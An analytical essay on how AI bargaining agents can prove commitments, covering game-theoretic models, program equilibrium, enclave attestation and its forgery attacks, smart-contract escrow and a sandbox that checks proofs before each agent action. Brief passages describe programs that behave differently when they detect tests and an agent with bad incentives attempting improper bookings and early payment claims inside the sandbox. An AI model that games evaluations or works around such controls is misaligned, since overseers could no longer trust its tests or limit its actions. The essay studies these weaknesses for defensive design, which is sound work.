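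People in an experiment did learn to commit. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time and 20 leaders in each version. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose the committing action in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. (Without noise, it went from 15 to 14, and Huck and Müller suspected that the students had become bored.)

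Bagwell's argument also requires the follower to know exactly what the leader will do. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies leaders who know something about themselves that the follower doesn't. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains that the follower then can't deduce the leader's action from the equilibrium alone, so it has a reason to use the signal, which gives the leader a reason to commit. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think real followers are almost always uncertain in this way, so they doubt that the value of commitment disappears in practice.

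The ten-unit example supports them, even when very few agents are bound for other reasons. Once x exceeds about 1.5%, a claimant that passes the check is more than 60% likely to be bound, even if nobody binds for strategic gain. The counterpart should therefore concede, which gives other claimants a reason to bind too. Only the third equilibrium then remains.

### When looking has a price

A counterpart may also need resources, such as computing time to check a proof, to find out whether a claimant is bound. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied games with a finite number of actions in which the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly if it pays a fee, and otherwise sees nothing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report Várdy's finding that the value of commitment is lost in every equilibrium without randomisation, however small the fee,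 because a follower that already knows what the leader will do won't pay to see it. They report that if the fee is low enough, a mixed equilibrium also exists that keeps the full value.

Suppose looking reduces the counterpart's payoff by 0.03 units in the ten-unit example, and binding still reduces the claimant's by 1. In one equilibrium, nobody binds and nobody looks. In another, claimants bind 99% of the time, and the counterpart looks in one encounter out of three and concedes without looking in the other two. The 1% who bluff are just enough to make looking worth 0.03 units, and the counterpart looks often enough that bluffing is no better than binding. The claimant gets 7, exactly what it would get if looking were free. In a third equilibrium, 1.5% of claimants bind, and the claimant gets only 5. Here too, the equilibria that lose the value of commitment disappear once x exceeds 1.5%,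 because looking is then better for the counterpart than resisting everyone.

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests such as lobbying, in which each side chooses how much effort to spend and the follower can pay to see the leader's effort. They found that commitment loses all its value, however small the fee, in every subgame perfect equilibrium (one in which players act in their own interest at every stage). Effort can take any value, and the leader always has a single best level, so it never randomises. The follower can work out that level, so it doesn't pay to see it.

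Tournaments are different because the result depends on luck as well as effort. The second long jumper, for example, sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard they tried. Even a follower who knows the leader's effort exactly can therefore learn something by looking, and if the fee for looking is small enough, commitment keeps its full value.

Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extended the negative result to standard models of competition on quantity and price, but found that the value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, showed that when the follower in a contest can choose how precise a signal to pay for, there is also a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves this value.

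Whether a proof is all-or-nothing therefore also matters here. A claimant that can only be bound or unbound may keep the value of commitment by being slightly unpredictable about which it chooses. A claimant that chooses its degree of commitment on a continuous scale, and has a single best degree, may lose that value unless the counterpart has some other reason to look.

### Refusing to look

In these models, the follower doesn't look because it expects to learn nothing. A follower may also have a reason to avoid useful information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which the follower gets 6 if the leader knows the follower can't observe its choice, and 2 if the leader knows the follower can. The follower is hurt by the leader's knowledge that it has the information, not by the information itself. If the leader is unsure, its choice depends on how likely it thinks the follower is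 to observe it. The leader acts as if unobserved when that probability is below two-thirds, and commits when it is above three-quarters.

The same holds in the ten-unit example with one-sided binding. If the counterpart will look, every claimant with k below 3 binds, and the counterpart gets 2. If claimants know that it won't look, none of them binds for strategic gain. The counterpart can then resist everyone and get 5(1 − x) on average, since it gets nothing from the share x of agents that are bound for other reasons. The counterpart does better by refusing to look if x is below 0.6. With x = 0.1, refusing gets it 4.5 units instead of 2, but one encounter in ten ends in conflict.

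In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a firm that uses this tactic by handing its unpaid bills to a collection agency. The firm can still send demands to its debtors, but it is no longer available to hear their pleas or threats. The debtors gain little by preparing a threat that won't reach anyone who could give in.

Refusing to look has the same weakness as other commitments, because once a claimant has bound itself, the counterpart would rather know and concede. A claimant that expects the counterpart to look will bind anyway. So the refusal works only if the counterpart can bind itself not to look and the claimant learns of this before deciding whether to bind.

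DiGiovanni's model allows for this. Before the bargaining starts, each agent can open or close an information channel, such as a server both trust, that shows it what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni suggests that Alice might close hers because she wants to commit to a sophisticated way of bargaining that she can't yet make credible. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. By closing her channel until she is ready, she tries to show him that it won't. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, since Bob might do the same. Both could then bind themselves without seeing what the other has committed to, as in the game where 36% of encounters end in conflict.

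Looking at a counterpart's program can invite a higher demand. DiGiovanni imagines that Alice registers her program (the procedure she will bargain by) on a server, and that it can detect whether Bob looked at it before choosing his own. If he looked, he probably did so to adapt to her demands, which is some evidence that he will concede, so she does better by demanding more. Bob can look and accept a worse deal, or commit without looking and risk a conflict. Which is better depends on how he feels about risk and how he expects a conflict to go.

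### What an unread proof reveals

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so it contains no bluffers. In the ten-unit example, the counterpart has to decide what to believe about a claimant whose proof it hasn't seen. If the counterpart's channel was closed, it would have seen no proof whether or not the claimant was bound, so the missing proof isn't evidence either way. The counterpart then has to rely on what it already knows about who chooses to bind.

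That depends on what the claimants thought when they chose. Suppose binding and proving costs each of them less than 3 units, all bound claimants send proof if they think the counterpart will read it, and a share x of claimants is bound for other reasons.

| The counterpart's channel | What the other claimants do | Probability that a claimant is bound if the counterpart has seen no proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
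| Open, and claimants know it | bind and send proof | 0 |
| Closed, and claimants know it | stay unbound | x |
| Closed, but claimants think it is open | bind and send proof | 1 |

The sceptical belief is correct only in the first row. In the third, a counterpart that held it would resist claimants that had all bound themselves and sent proof, so every encounter would end in conflict. Closing the channel secretly doesn't help the counterpart, just as binding secretly doesn't help the claimant.

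Opening the channel later doesn't always help. If claimants knew it was closed, those bound for other reasons had no incentive to send a proof, particularly if sending one has any downside. So if the counterpart finds no proof when it finally looks, it can't conclude that a claimant is unbound until that claimant has had a new chance to respond. A server that records each visit would let claimants see when the counterpart was reading, but Alice could also use that record to learn that Bob had looked, and so when to raise her demand.

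## What code, escrow and attestation can prove about an agent

The unraveling argument assumes that every bound agent can prove it is bound. In the ten-unit example, a complete proof would have to show that, if the counterpart resists, neither the claimant nor anyone acting for it can do better than conflict by settling for less than 8 units. Schelling's buyer can't prove this by showing the seller a recorded contract, which is evidence that the buyer made the bet, because the other party to the bet may have released the buyer since. Code, escrow and attestation leave similar gaps in different places. This section's application of them to the ten-unit example is original.

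### Reading the other side's program

A claimant can prove a commitment most directly by handing over its program. Suppose the program accepts any offer of at least 8 units and refuses everything else. A counterpart that can read code will see that this program never accepts an offer of 5.

Game theorists have studied this kind of openness since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes his setting as one in which players submit programs to play on their behalf, and each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program.

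Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show what access to code makes possible. Two players each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Without access to each other's code, both defect. If they instead play through programs that can read each other's code, both can submit CliqueBot, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. Both then cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it.

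Cooperation is fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run their opponents' code, so they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same. DupocBot, which Duclaux and colleagues analyse, instead cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although each seems to be waiting for the other. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, since its proof system proves only true statements.

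All of this assumes that each program receives the other's real source. A claimant could show one program and run another, or replace the program it showed as soon as the counterpart resists. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits, it could get any action it likes from another program that looks the same to its opponent. They find that if both players have undetectable deviations, then without randomising, the program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game, so reading programs makes no difference. A claimant that can swap its stubborn program for a flexible one therefore tells the counterpart no more by showing the code than by saying "8 or nothing".

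Testing the program with trial offers doesn't solve this. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player who knows which inputs are tests can behave differently on all the others. Testing therefore works only if the program can't tell a test from a real offer. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

One answer is to give the program to a server that both sides trust, like the one in DiGiovanni's model, and let only that copy accept offers. The proof is then only as trustworthy as the server's operator. Remote attestation is meant to let both sides rely on a processor instead.

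### What an attestation covers

The claimant's owner starts the program in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, puts it in a report, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The counterpart checks the signature and the certificate. It also builds the program from the source code it has read and checks that the fingerprints match. To rule out an old report, it can send a random number beforehand and check that the report includes it.

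*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) says that an attestation report lets the counterpart confirm that the expected code is running in a genuine enclave, on a platform with known hardware, firmware version and patch level. This answers much of the question about the copy.

The fingerprint can be hard to interpret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, compares the large cloud providers. Google publishes and signs the firmware that starts its protected machines, but doesn't publish the source code. Microsoft publishes source code for the layer it runs underneath the customer's system, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it. Customers of either service therefore still have to trust the operator.

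An AI agent is also more than one program. Forough and colleagues stress that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest, since memory services, tools and links to other agents may lie outside the enclave. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built Omega, which extends the fingerprint to the agent's model, fine-tuning adapters and tools. They assume that the hardware works correctly and don't defend against physical attacks or an operator that denies service.

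The last exclusion matters a great deal for a claim of commitment. Even if the claimant's report is perfect and its program really does refuse anything below 8, the owner can respond to a counterpart who resists by switching the machine off and sending a second agent that accepts 5. The report would still be accurate, because it described only one program on one machine. The owner was always free to run other programs or sign side contracts.

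To close this gap, the program has to control something that any settlement requires, such as the only key that can sign an agreement. The owner then can't back down by switching the machine off, because that would prevent a settlement and leave both sides with nothing, which is the outcome a bound claimant threatens.

### Forged reports

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let anyone with physical access to a server forge attestations using equipment that costs under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues could sign reports for programs that ran without any protection, and the reports passed as coming from a fully trusted, up-to-date Intel machine. They also passed off a report on an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer as their own. AMD's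 server enclaves were also vulnerable to physical attack.

Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind out of scope because they designed server enclaves for data centres that keep strangers away from the machines. That assumption is reasonable when a bank rents a server from a cloud company, but it fails when a claimant wants to prove something about a program on its own server, because the claimant has both physical access and a reason to forge an attestation.

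Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, says that waiting for robust hardware fixes "is not realistic as of 2026". The stopgap is a second certificate, which shows who manages the machine. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its processors, and a verifier compares it with the identifier in the attestation. The additional check takes a few thousandths of a second. AMD has a similar scheme for cloud providers, and Intel has one that any owner of suitable machines can use. (Accounts of Intel's scheme differ. Sakurai reports that Intel ships it with its attestation software, while the Ritual employee's overview describes the tooling as not yet live.)

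These certificates are useful only if the organisation that signs them keeps attackers away from its machines. A claimant that certifies its own data centre therefore adds no proof, and needs someone independent to host its program. According to the Ritual employee, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

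### Putting something at stake

A claimant can instead make backing down expensive by placing an asset in escrow with a third party or a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money. With a smart contract, the counterpart can look up the deposit on the blockchain's public ledger and read the payout rule in the code. The counterpart has then verified that the contract will send the stake to a certain address if the ledger records a certain event.

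The stake has to be large enough. In the original ten-unit example, a stake of more than 5 units is enough to make the claimant hold out. But if the counterpart can make a final offer, a claimant with a stake of 6 would accept anything above 6, since it would still come out ahead after losing the stake. The counterpart could then offer slightly more than 6 and keep nearly 4 units instead of 2. The claimant needs a stake of 8 to hold firm at 8.

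The required stake also depends on how bad a conflict would be. Suppose the claimant would lose 4 units in a conflict, in addition to the deal. Backing down for 5 units is then better than fighting if the stake is below 9. A counterpart can therefore weaken the commitment without touching the escrow if it can make conflict worse for the claimant after the stake is deposited.

It also matters who receives the stake. If it goes to the counterpart, the two can settle for 5 each and agree that the counterpart will return the stake. Schelling's bet had the same weakness. Destroying the stake avoids this problem. Sending it to a stranger's address may not, since the ledger doesn't show whether the claimant owns that address or whether somebody has promised to reimburse the claimant.

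A smart contract also reacts only to the events it receives. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn that even a credible commitment may act on inputs that don't reflect the true state of the world. For instance, the counterpart could officially concede and pay the claimant 8 units, and the claimant could return 3 through another account. Each would end up with 5, but the contract would record a concession and release the stake. A second smart contract could enforce the rebate, so the two sides wouldn't need to trust each other.

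Finally, somebody may be able to change the rule. Developers often keep an administrator key that can pause a smart contract or withdraw its funds. They may also make the contract upgradeable, for example by having a fixed address pass each request to a second program that the key's holder can replace. These powers are useful because bugs in smart contracts can be expensive. But a counterpart that reads the current rule then learns only what the key's holder has chosen to leave in place.

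Even a contract without such a key depends on the blockchain it runs on. In 2016, an attacker used a bug to take around $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. The Ethereum community then changed the blockchain itself so that the investors got their money back.

### Why it is harder to prove that there is no way out

A claimant can prove that a rule exists by showing it, but proving that nothing can override the rule requires ruling out every key, copy, contract and person that might. This is feasible within a single program, because the counterpart has all the code and can check that no part of it changes the rule. But there is no complete list of what could override the rule from outside the program.

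Cryptographic keys give a simple, precise example of the difficulty. On a blockchain, whoever can sign with an account's private key controls its assets. Standard methods let someone prove they can use a key without revealing it, but these methods don't prove that one person holds the whole key and can use it freely. Several people might each hold a part, or the key might be stored in an enclave that signs only what its program allows. Cryptographers call such a key encumbered, and outsiders can't distinguish its signatures from any others.

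*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform built to show that the assumption that a single person or entity controls a private key is fragile. For example, a voter could encumber a key so that a vote buyer decides how it is used to vote, and nobody else could tell. The buyer could then be sure how the vote is cast, which Schelling's secret ballot is meant to prevent.

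*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) presents a countermeasure, the proof of complete knowledge, and a prototype in which a smart contract checks these proofs. According to *DAO Decentralization* (2023), such a proof shows that an eavesdropper has seen, or could have seen, the entire private key. An encumbered wallet must never produce one, because its restrictions are worthless once the key is exposed.

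The method shows that no rule restricts the owner's use of this key by proving where the key has been. This establishes that the owner is free, at least as far as this key is concerned, which is the opposite of what a bound claimant wants to prove. Asking for such a proof would not expose a claimant that falsely says an enclave controls its key. The bluffer would decline, and so would a bound agent, since only a free owner could give the proof. The test therefore reveals something only about those who want to show that they are unbound.

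A bound claimant has to prove that no copy of the key exists outside the enclave. The best available approach is for the attested program to create the key itself and contain no function that exports it. The counterpart can check both in the code. This proof fails if the hardware fails. It also covers only that key, so the claimant may still have another way to settle, such as a different account or an ordinary signature on paper.

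### One proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to combine these tools. Two parties write their agreement as a formal contract, and the agent works inside a sandbox, the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The system doesn't try to prove anything about the agent itself.

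Their running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency, whose agent is to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract sets three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- Only the designated consulate receives the passport.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

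Before work starts, both sides use remote attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The family places the passport and a separate €300 escrow in the Airlock. The agency gets the €300 once the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The example follows an agent that has been given bad incentives and bad information.

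| What the agent tries | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Book a hotel that pays the agency a commission | The Airlock rejects it, because the hotel has no qualifying rating |
| Ask for a rating of that hotel, then ask again | The rating is 5 both times, because the first answer stays on record |
| Book a different hotel, with a rating of 8, for €900 | The booking goes through |
| Send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email | The Airlock rejects it, because the address isn't the consulate's |
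| Claim the €300 before the visa arrives | The Airlock rejects it, because the task isn't complete |
| Claim the €300 after the consulate grants the visa | The agency gets the money, without further approval from the family |

The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud. In the first case, the agent would have to prove a false statement, which has no correct proof.

Every tool comes with a model that lists the states an action might lead to. The agent must prove both that the model covers its proposed action and that every state the action might lead to satisfies the contract. Without the first requirement, an action outside the model would pass automatically, because the model would list no bad outcomes for it. The agent may not see everything, so its proof must hold in every situation consistent with what it does see. After the €900 booking, it can prove that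 another booking capped at €1,100 is within budget, but it can't prove this for one capped at €1,101.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. This relies on several assumptions, none of them about the agent:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs. (Using several independent checkers would reduce the risk.)
- The Airlock's software works as intended and the agent can't get around it.
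- The models include everything that the tools and outside services might do, and the records match the world. A hotel that confirms a room must actually hold it.
- The formal conditions express what the parties wanted. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, could produce a useless trip without any breach.
- Where the contract calls for judgement, such as rating a hotel, the parties accept the verdict of a procedure they chose in advance, which a flattering description might sway.

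Attestation is another weak point. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs, not who runs it. After the 2025 attacks, that is too optimistic when the host could gain from forgery, so the parties should also check who has physical access to the machine.

A claimant in the ten-unit example could use such a system by giving an Airlock sole authority to sign the settlement, on the condition that the claimant's share is at least 8. The counterpart would then know that no argument or threat could make this agent accept 5 through this channel. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system for one agent under one contract, so it can't stop the owner from sending another agent that also has authority to settle. They recognise that credible commitments can strengthen threats, and suggest requiring additional approval or disclosure for some contracts.

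### A promise to forget

Showing a program to prove a commitment can reveal more than the commitment itself. The counterpart may learn trade secrets, or how the claimant would behave in other negotiations, and will keep that knowledge even if the talks fail. Inventors have long had this problem with investors, who won't pay for an idea before seeing it but can then use it without paying.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution named after non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent, which has a maximum budget. If both agents accept a price, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, the enclave deletes everything. The investor thus makes an enforceable promise to forget what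 its agent saw unless it pays.

In their model, an invention is worth some amount with the investor's help and a fraction of that without it. Each agent gets half the gain from working together. If the invention is worth 100 with help and 40 without, the gain is 60, so the investor pays the inventor 70 and keeps 30. Without the enclave, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40, and the investor gets 0.

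The protection has a limit, because a valuable enough secret makes it worthwhile to break the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers so that a certain number, k, would have to collude. If each has a probability p of being caught and would pay a penalty C, their formula for the most valuable secret that is safe is

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

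With a 10% chance of detection, a single provider can safely protect a secret worth up to about a ninth of the penalty. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to about 1.1 times the penalty. An inventor whose invention is worth more than the limit can still benefit by revealing part of it.

A claimant could use the same arrangement to prove its commitment. The counterpart's inspector would enter the enclave, read the claimant's whole program and send out one word, "bound" or "unbound". The claimant would need to trust that the inspector can send nothing else, and the counterpart would need to trust that the inspected program is the one that will act.

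A narrower cryptographic proof could establish a single fact without an inspector. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the recipient has to know what to ask. In their example, a buyer learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol and assumes it is a forklift, but it is an elephant. Similarly, a counterpart that asks only whether the program ever accepts less than 8 may not learn whether someone can replace the program.

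The investor's budget is also a way to commit, much like the $16,000 limit in Schelling's house example. By giving its agent only 50, the investor could buy the invention above for 50 instead of 70, since the inventor would make only 40 without a deal. But it would lose any deal with an inventor who could make more than 50 alone. Stephenson and colleagues note that an inventor who can divide the invention can respond by offering less of it. By their formulas, the inventor would sell about 71% of the invention for the 50 and keep the rest, leaving the investor with a gain of about 21, less than the 30 it would have made without the limit. They also suggest letting each side inspect the budget beforehand.

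### The network and the program around it

Most of these proofs concern ordinary software, and they are becoming much easier to produce. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is now removing this obstacle, because language models can translate statements into formal language and find formal proofs at scale, while checking a proof still takes little effort. They cite a recent project that used a language model to develop a substantial proof that a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, works correctly.

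Such a proof has an exact scope. It might establish that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, without covering larger inputs. Verifying that a short program never signs a settlement below 8 is the same kind of task, and considerably easier than verifying an operating system.

An attestation can identify a large neural network by its fingerprint, as in Omega. Cryptography can also prove that a particular output came from running a particular network on a particular input. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that this was possible for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 10 to 20 times the normal running time. But such a proof covers only one run, and a commitment has to hold for every offer the counterpart might make. The proof doesn't establish what the network would do if the counterpart phrased its offer differently.

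Both Omega and Proof-Carrying Contracts avoid the problem by leaving the network's behaviour open and restricting what it can do. For a bargaining agent, this means the language model negotiates and a small program around it blocks any acceptance below 8. The counterpart needs to verify only the program and the fact that it alone can settle.

This works for agents that accept an external rule, but it doesn't help an agent that would refuse a low offer because of its training or values, like the unforgiving agents Clifton describes. Such an agent can reveal its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and let the counterpart test it without limit. The tests may be good evidence, but a network that has refused 5 units a million times could still accept them next time. The agent could prove its commitment by letting a small program control its acceptances, if its owner agreed and both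 sides trusted the host.

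## Bound agents without proof, and forged proofs

An agent that refuses low offers because of its training can be bound without proof. An owner who isn't bound can also forge an attestation. The sceptical belief doesn't account for either case, and how much that matters depends largely on how common bound agents are. The calculations below that use the ten-unit example are again original.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

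Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the firm's share price without changing its earnings. The unraveling argument implies that they should release it. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, and managers without one can't prove they lack one.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with five equally likely product qualities, half of the sellers at each quality have no proof. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has quality 1, because many good sellers are silent too. The price buyers pay a silent seller settles at 2.57. Sellers who can prove a quality of 3 or more do so, and those with proof of quality 1 or 2 hide it. If only one seller in ten lacks proof, the price for a silent seller drops to 1.71, and only sellers of quality 1 hide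 their proof.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that managers disclose only part of what they know. They added that outside bad news can expose a manager who was hiding something. If buyers in the example learn from another source that the quality is at most 3, the price they pay a silent seller falls from 2.57 to 1.75. A seller with proof of quality 2 now does better by showing it, which reveals that the seller had withheld it.

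### When only some bound agents have proof

Suppose that a share q of bound claimants have a free proof and use it. The claimants without proof then consist of the other bound agents, p(1 − q), and all the unbound ones, 1 − p. The counterpart's belief that a claimant without proof is bound is therefore

b = p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

At p = 0.3 this never exceeds 0.3, so the counterpart resists every claimant without proof. Each bound agent that acquires a proof avoids a conflict, so the conflict rate falls steadily from 30% to zero as q rises.

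At p = 0.7 the pattern is quite different.

| Share of bound claimants with proof (q) | Belief that a claimant without proof is bound | Response to a missing proof | Encounters ending in conflict | Counterpart's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | concede | none | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | concede | none | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | resist | 42% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | resist | 35% | 2.2 |
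| 0.8 | 0.32 | resist | 14% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0 | resist | none | 2.9 |

Bluffing works up to a q of about 0.36. Just above that, the counterpart starts to resist everyone without proof, and the conflict rate jumps from zero to 45%. The rate then falls as more bound agents acquire proofs. When half of them have proofs (q = 0.5), 35% of encounters end in conflict, so the two sides together are worse off than they would be with no proof technology.

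The counterpart does slightly better at q = 0.5 than at q = 0, because it no longer gives in to bluffers. Bound agents without proof do worse, getting 0 instead of 8, and so do unbound agents, which get 5 instead of 8. Bound agents with proof still get 8, and when they show it, the counterpart becomes less confident that agents without proof are bound.

The counterpart also has to know q. If q is 0.2 and the counterpart wrongly assumes that every bound agent has a proof, it resists when it should concede. This lowers the counterpart's average payoff by only 0.2 units, but 56% of encounters end in conflict.

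The sudden jump comes from the all-or-nothing response. In the earlier variant, where counterparts differ in how much they value conceding and a share b concede, conflict falls steadily as proofs spread. At p = 0.7, it falls from 21% with no proofs to 16% when half of the bound agents have one, and then to zero. Giving proofs to only some bound agents is therefore dangerous mainly when counterparts are much alike, as they might be if many were copies of one AI model.

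These figures hold p fixed. If claimants can choose whether to bind, the bound agents without proof will mostly be those bound for other reasons, such as law or training. Suppose these agents make up 10% of claimants, and everyone else can bind and prove it for 1 unit. If the counterpart resisted everyone without proof, all the others would bind and prove it. The only claimants without proof would then be bound, so resisting them would be a mistake. If the counterpart always conceded, none of the others would bind, and nine in ten claimants would be bluffing.

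In equilibrium, about 7% of claimants bluff, and the counterpart concedes to two-thirds of claimants without proof. Before it knows whether a claimant has proof, the counterpart's belief that the claimant is bound is 0.93. A missing proof lowers this to 0.6, so the sceptical belief that no claimant without proof is bound would be badly wrong. That belief becomes more accurate if many agents find binding not worthwhile, because these agents are unbound and also have no proof.

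### Forged proofs

Now suppose that every bound claimant has a proof, but a share f of unbound claimants can forge one for free. A missing proof still identifies an unbound agent. A proof, however, raises the counterpart's belief only to

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

At p = 0.3, this is at least 0.6 as long as f is no more than 2/7 (about 0.29). If f is higher, the counterpart also resists claimants with proof, and 30% of encounters end in conflict, as they would if proofs didn't exist. The same limit applied earlier to bare claims, because a free forgery is a bare claim that only some agents can make.

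A proof can get a concession only if f, the share of unbound agents who can forge proofs, is below a limit. That limit falls as bound agents become rarer, from 7% at p = 0.1 to 0.7% at p = 0.01. Larger demands also lower it. At p = 0.3, a claimant demanding 9 units can get a concession only if f is below 11%, while one demanding 6 can get a concession even if every unbound agent can forge.

Forgery usually costs something. Let k now stand for the price of a forgery, which any unbound claimant can buy, and let a successful bluff be worth 3 units. When k is below 3, the counterpart should not always concede to a proof, because every unbound claimant would then forge. Nor should it always resist, because then nobody would forge and every proof would be genuine. In equilibrium it concedes to a proof with probability k/3, so forgers break even on average, and two in seven unbound claimants forge.

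| Price of a forgery (k) | How often the counterpart concedes to a proof | Bound claimant's average payoff | Encounters ending in conflict | Counterpart's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.8 | 27% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.7 | 20% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 5.3 | 10% | 3.5 |
| more than 3 | always | 8 | none | 4.1 |

(These figures are for p = 0.3.)

A proof's value to a bound claimant therefore depends on how much a forgery costs relative to what a bluffer could win. If forging an attestation costs $1,000 and a successful bluff would win $300,000, a proof wins a concession once in 300 encounters. The same proof would be entirely convincing in a dispute over $500. Reusable forging equipment also lowers the cost of each forgery.

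The counterpart gets 3.5 units, the same as it would without any proofs, until forging a proof costs more than a bluff can win. Below that threshold, making forgery harder benefits only bound claimants.

Punishment can make forgery more expensive. If one forger in ten is caught later and has to pay 20 units, each forgery costs 2 units more on average. With unlimited fines, even a check that rarely catches forgers would deter them. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, note that arbitrarily severe punishments would make imperfect checks nearly as effective as perfect ones. In their main application, they rule this out by letting the agent leave without penalty after the result of the check. A claimant that can abandon one account and open another can also escape punishment, unless it has left a deposit.

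### Choosing a test that makes mistakes

Ball and Kattwinkel study a principal, such as a seller offering student discounts, who gives an agent a pass-fail test and then decides what the agent gets. The agent's type determines its chance of passing if it tries, but it can always fail on purpose, and the principal can't tell whether it tried. In one example, the first type always passes if it tries and the second type never does. The principal can reserve a good for the first type by giving it to whoever passes, but she can't reserve it for the second type, because the first type would fail on purpose to get it.

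Similarly, a counterpart that tests for commitment can reserve concessions for bound claimants, but it can't restrict an offer to unbound ones, because a bound claimant could withhold its proof and take the offer.

In another of their examples, a system checks whether a document matches the one requested and misses a mismatch with probability ε. Honest agents always pass, and everyone else passes with probability ε. If every unbound claimant attempts a forgery, ε has the same effect as f in the formula above. At p = 0.3, a system that misses 30% of forgeries is therefore useless to the counterpart.

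Real tests may also fail honest agents. Ball and Kattwinkel call test A more discerning than test B for a given type if the principal can convert results from A into results for B so that this type does as well as it would on B and no other type does better than it would on B. The conversion can be random, but a pass on A must be at least as likely as a fail to become a pass on B. If one test is the most discerning for a type, the principal loses nothing by always giving it to agents that claim to be that type.

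Sometimes no such test exists. Suppose test A passes 90% of bound claimants and 10% of unbound ones, and test B passes 60% and 3%. Neither is more discerning by this definition, and the better test for the ten-unit example depends on p.

| Share bound (p) | Test | Belief after a pass | Encounters ending in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | A | 0.79 | 3% |
| 0.3 | B | 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.1 | A | 0.50 | 10% |
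| 0.1 | B | 0.69 | 4% |

At p = 0.3 both tests persuade the counterpart to concede, and test A leads to fewer conflicts because fewer bound agents fail it. At p = 0.1 half of those who pass test A are bluffing, so the counterpart ignores the result. When bound agents are rare, avoiding false passes matters more than recognising every bound agent.

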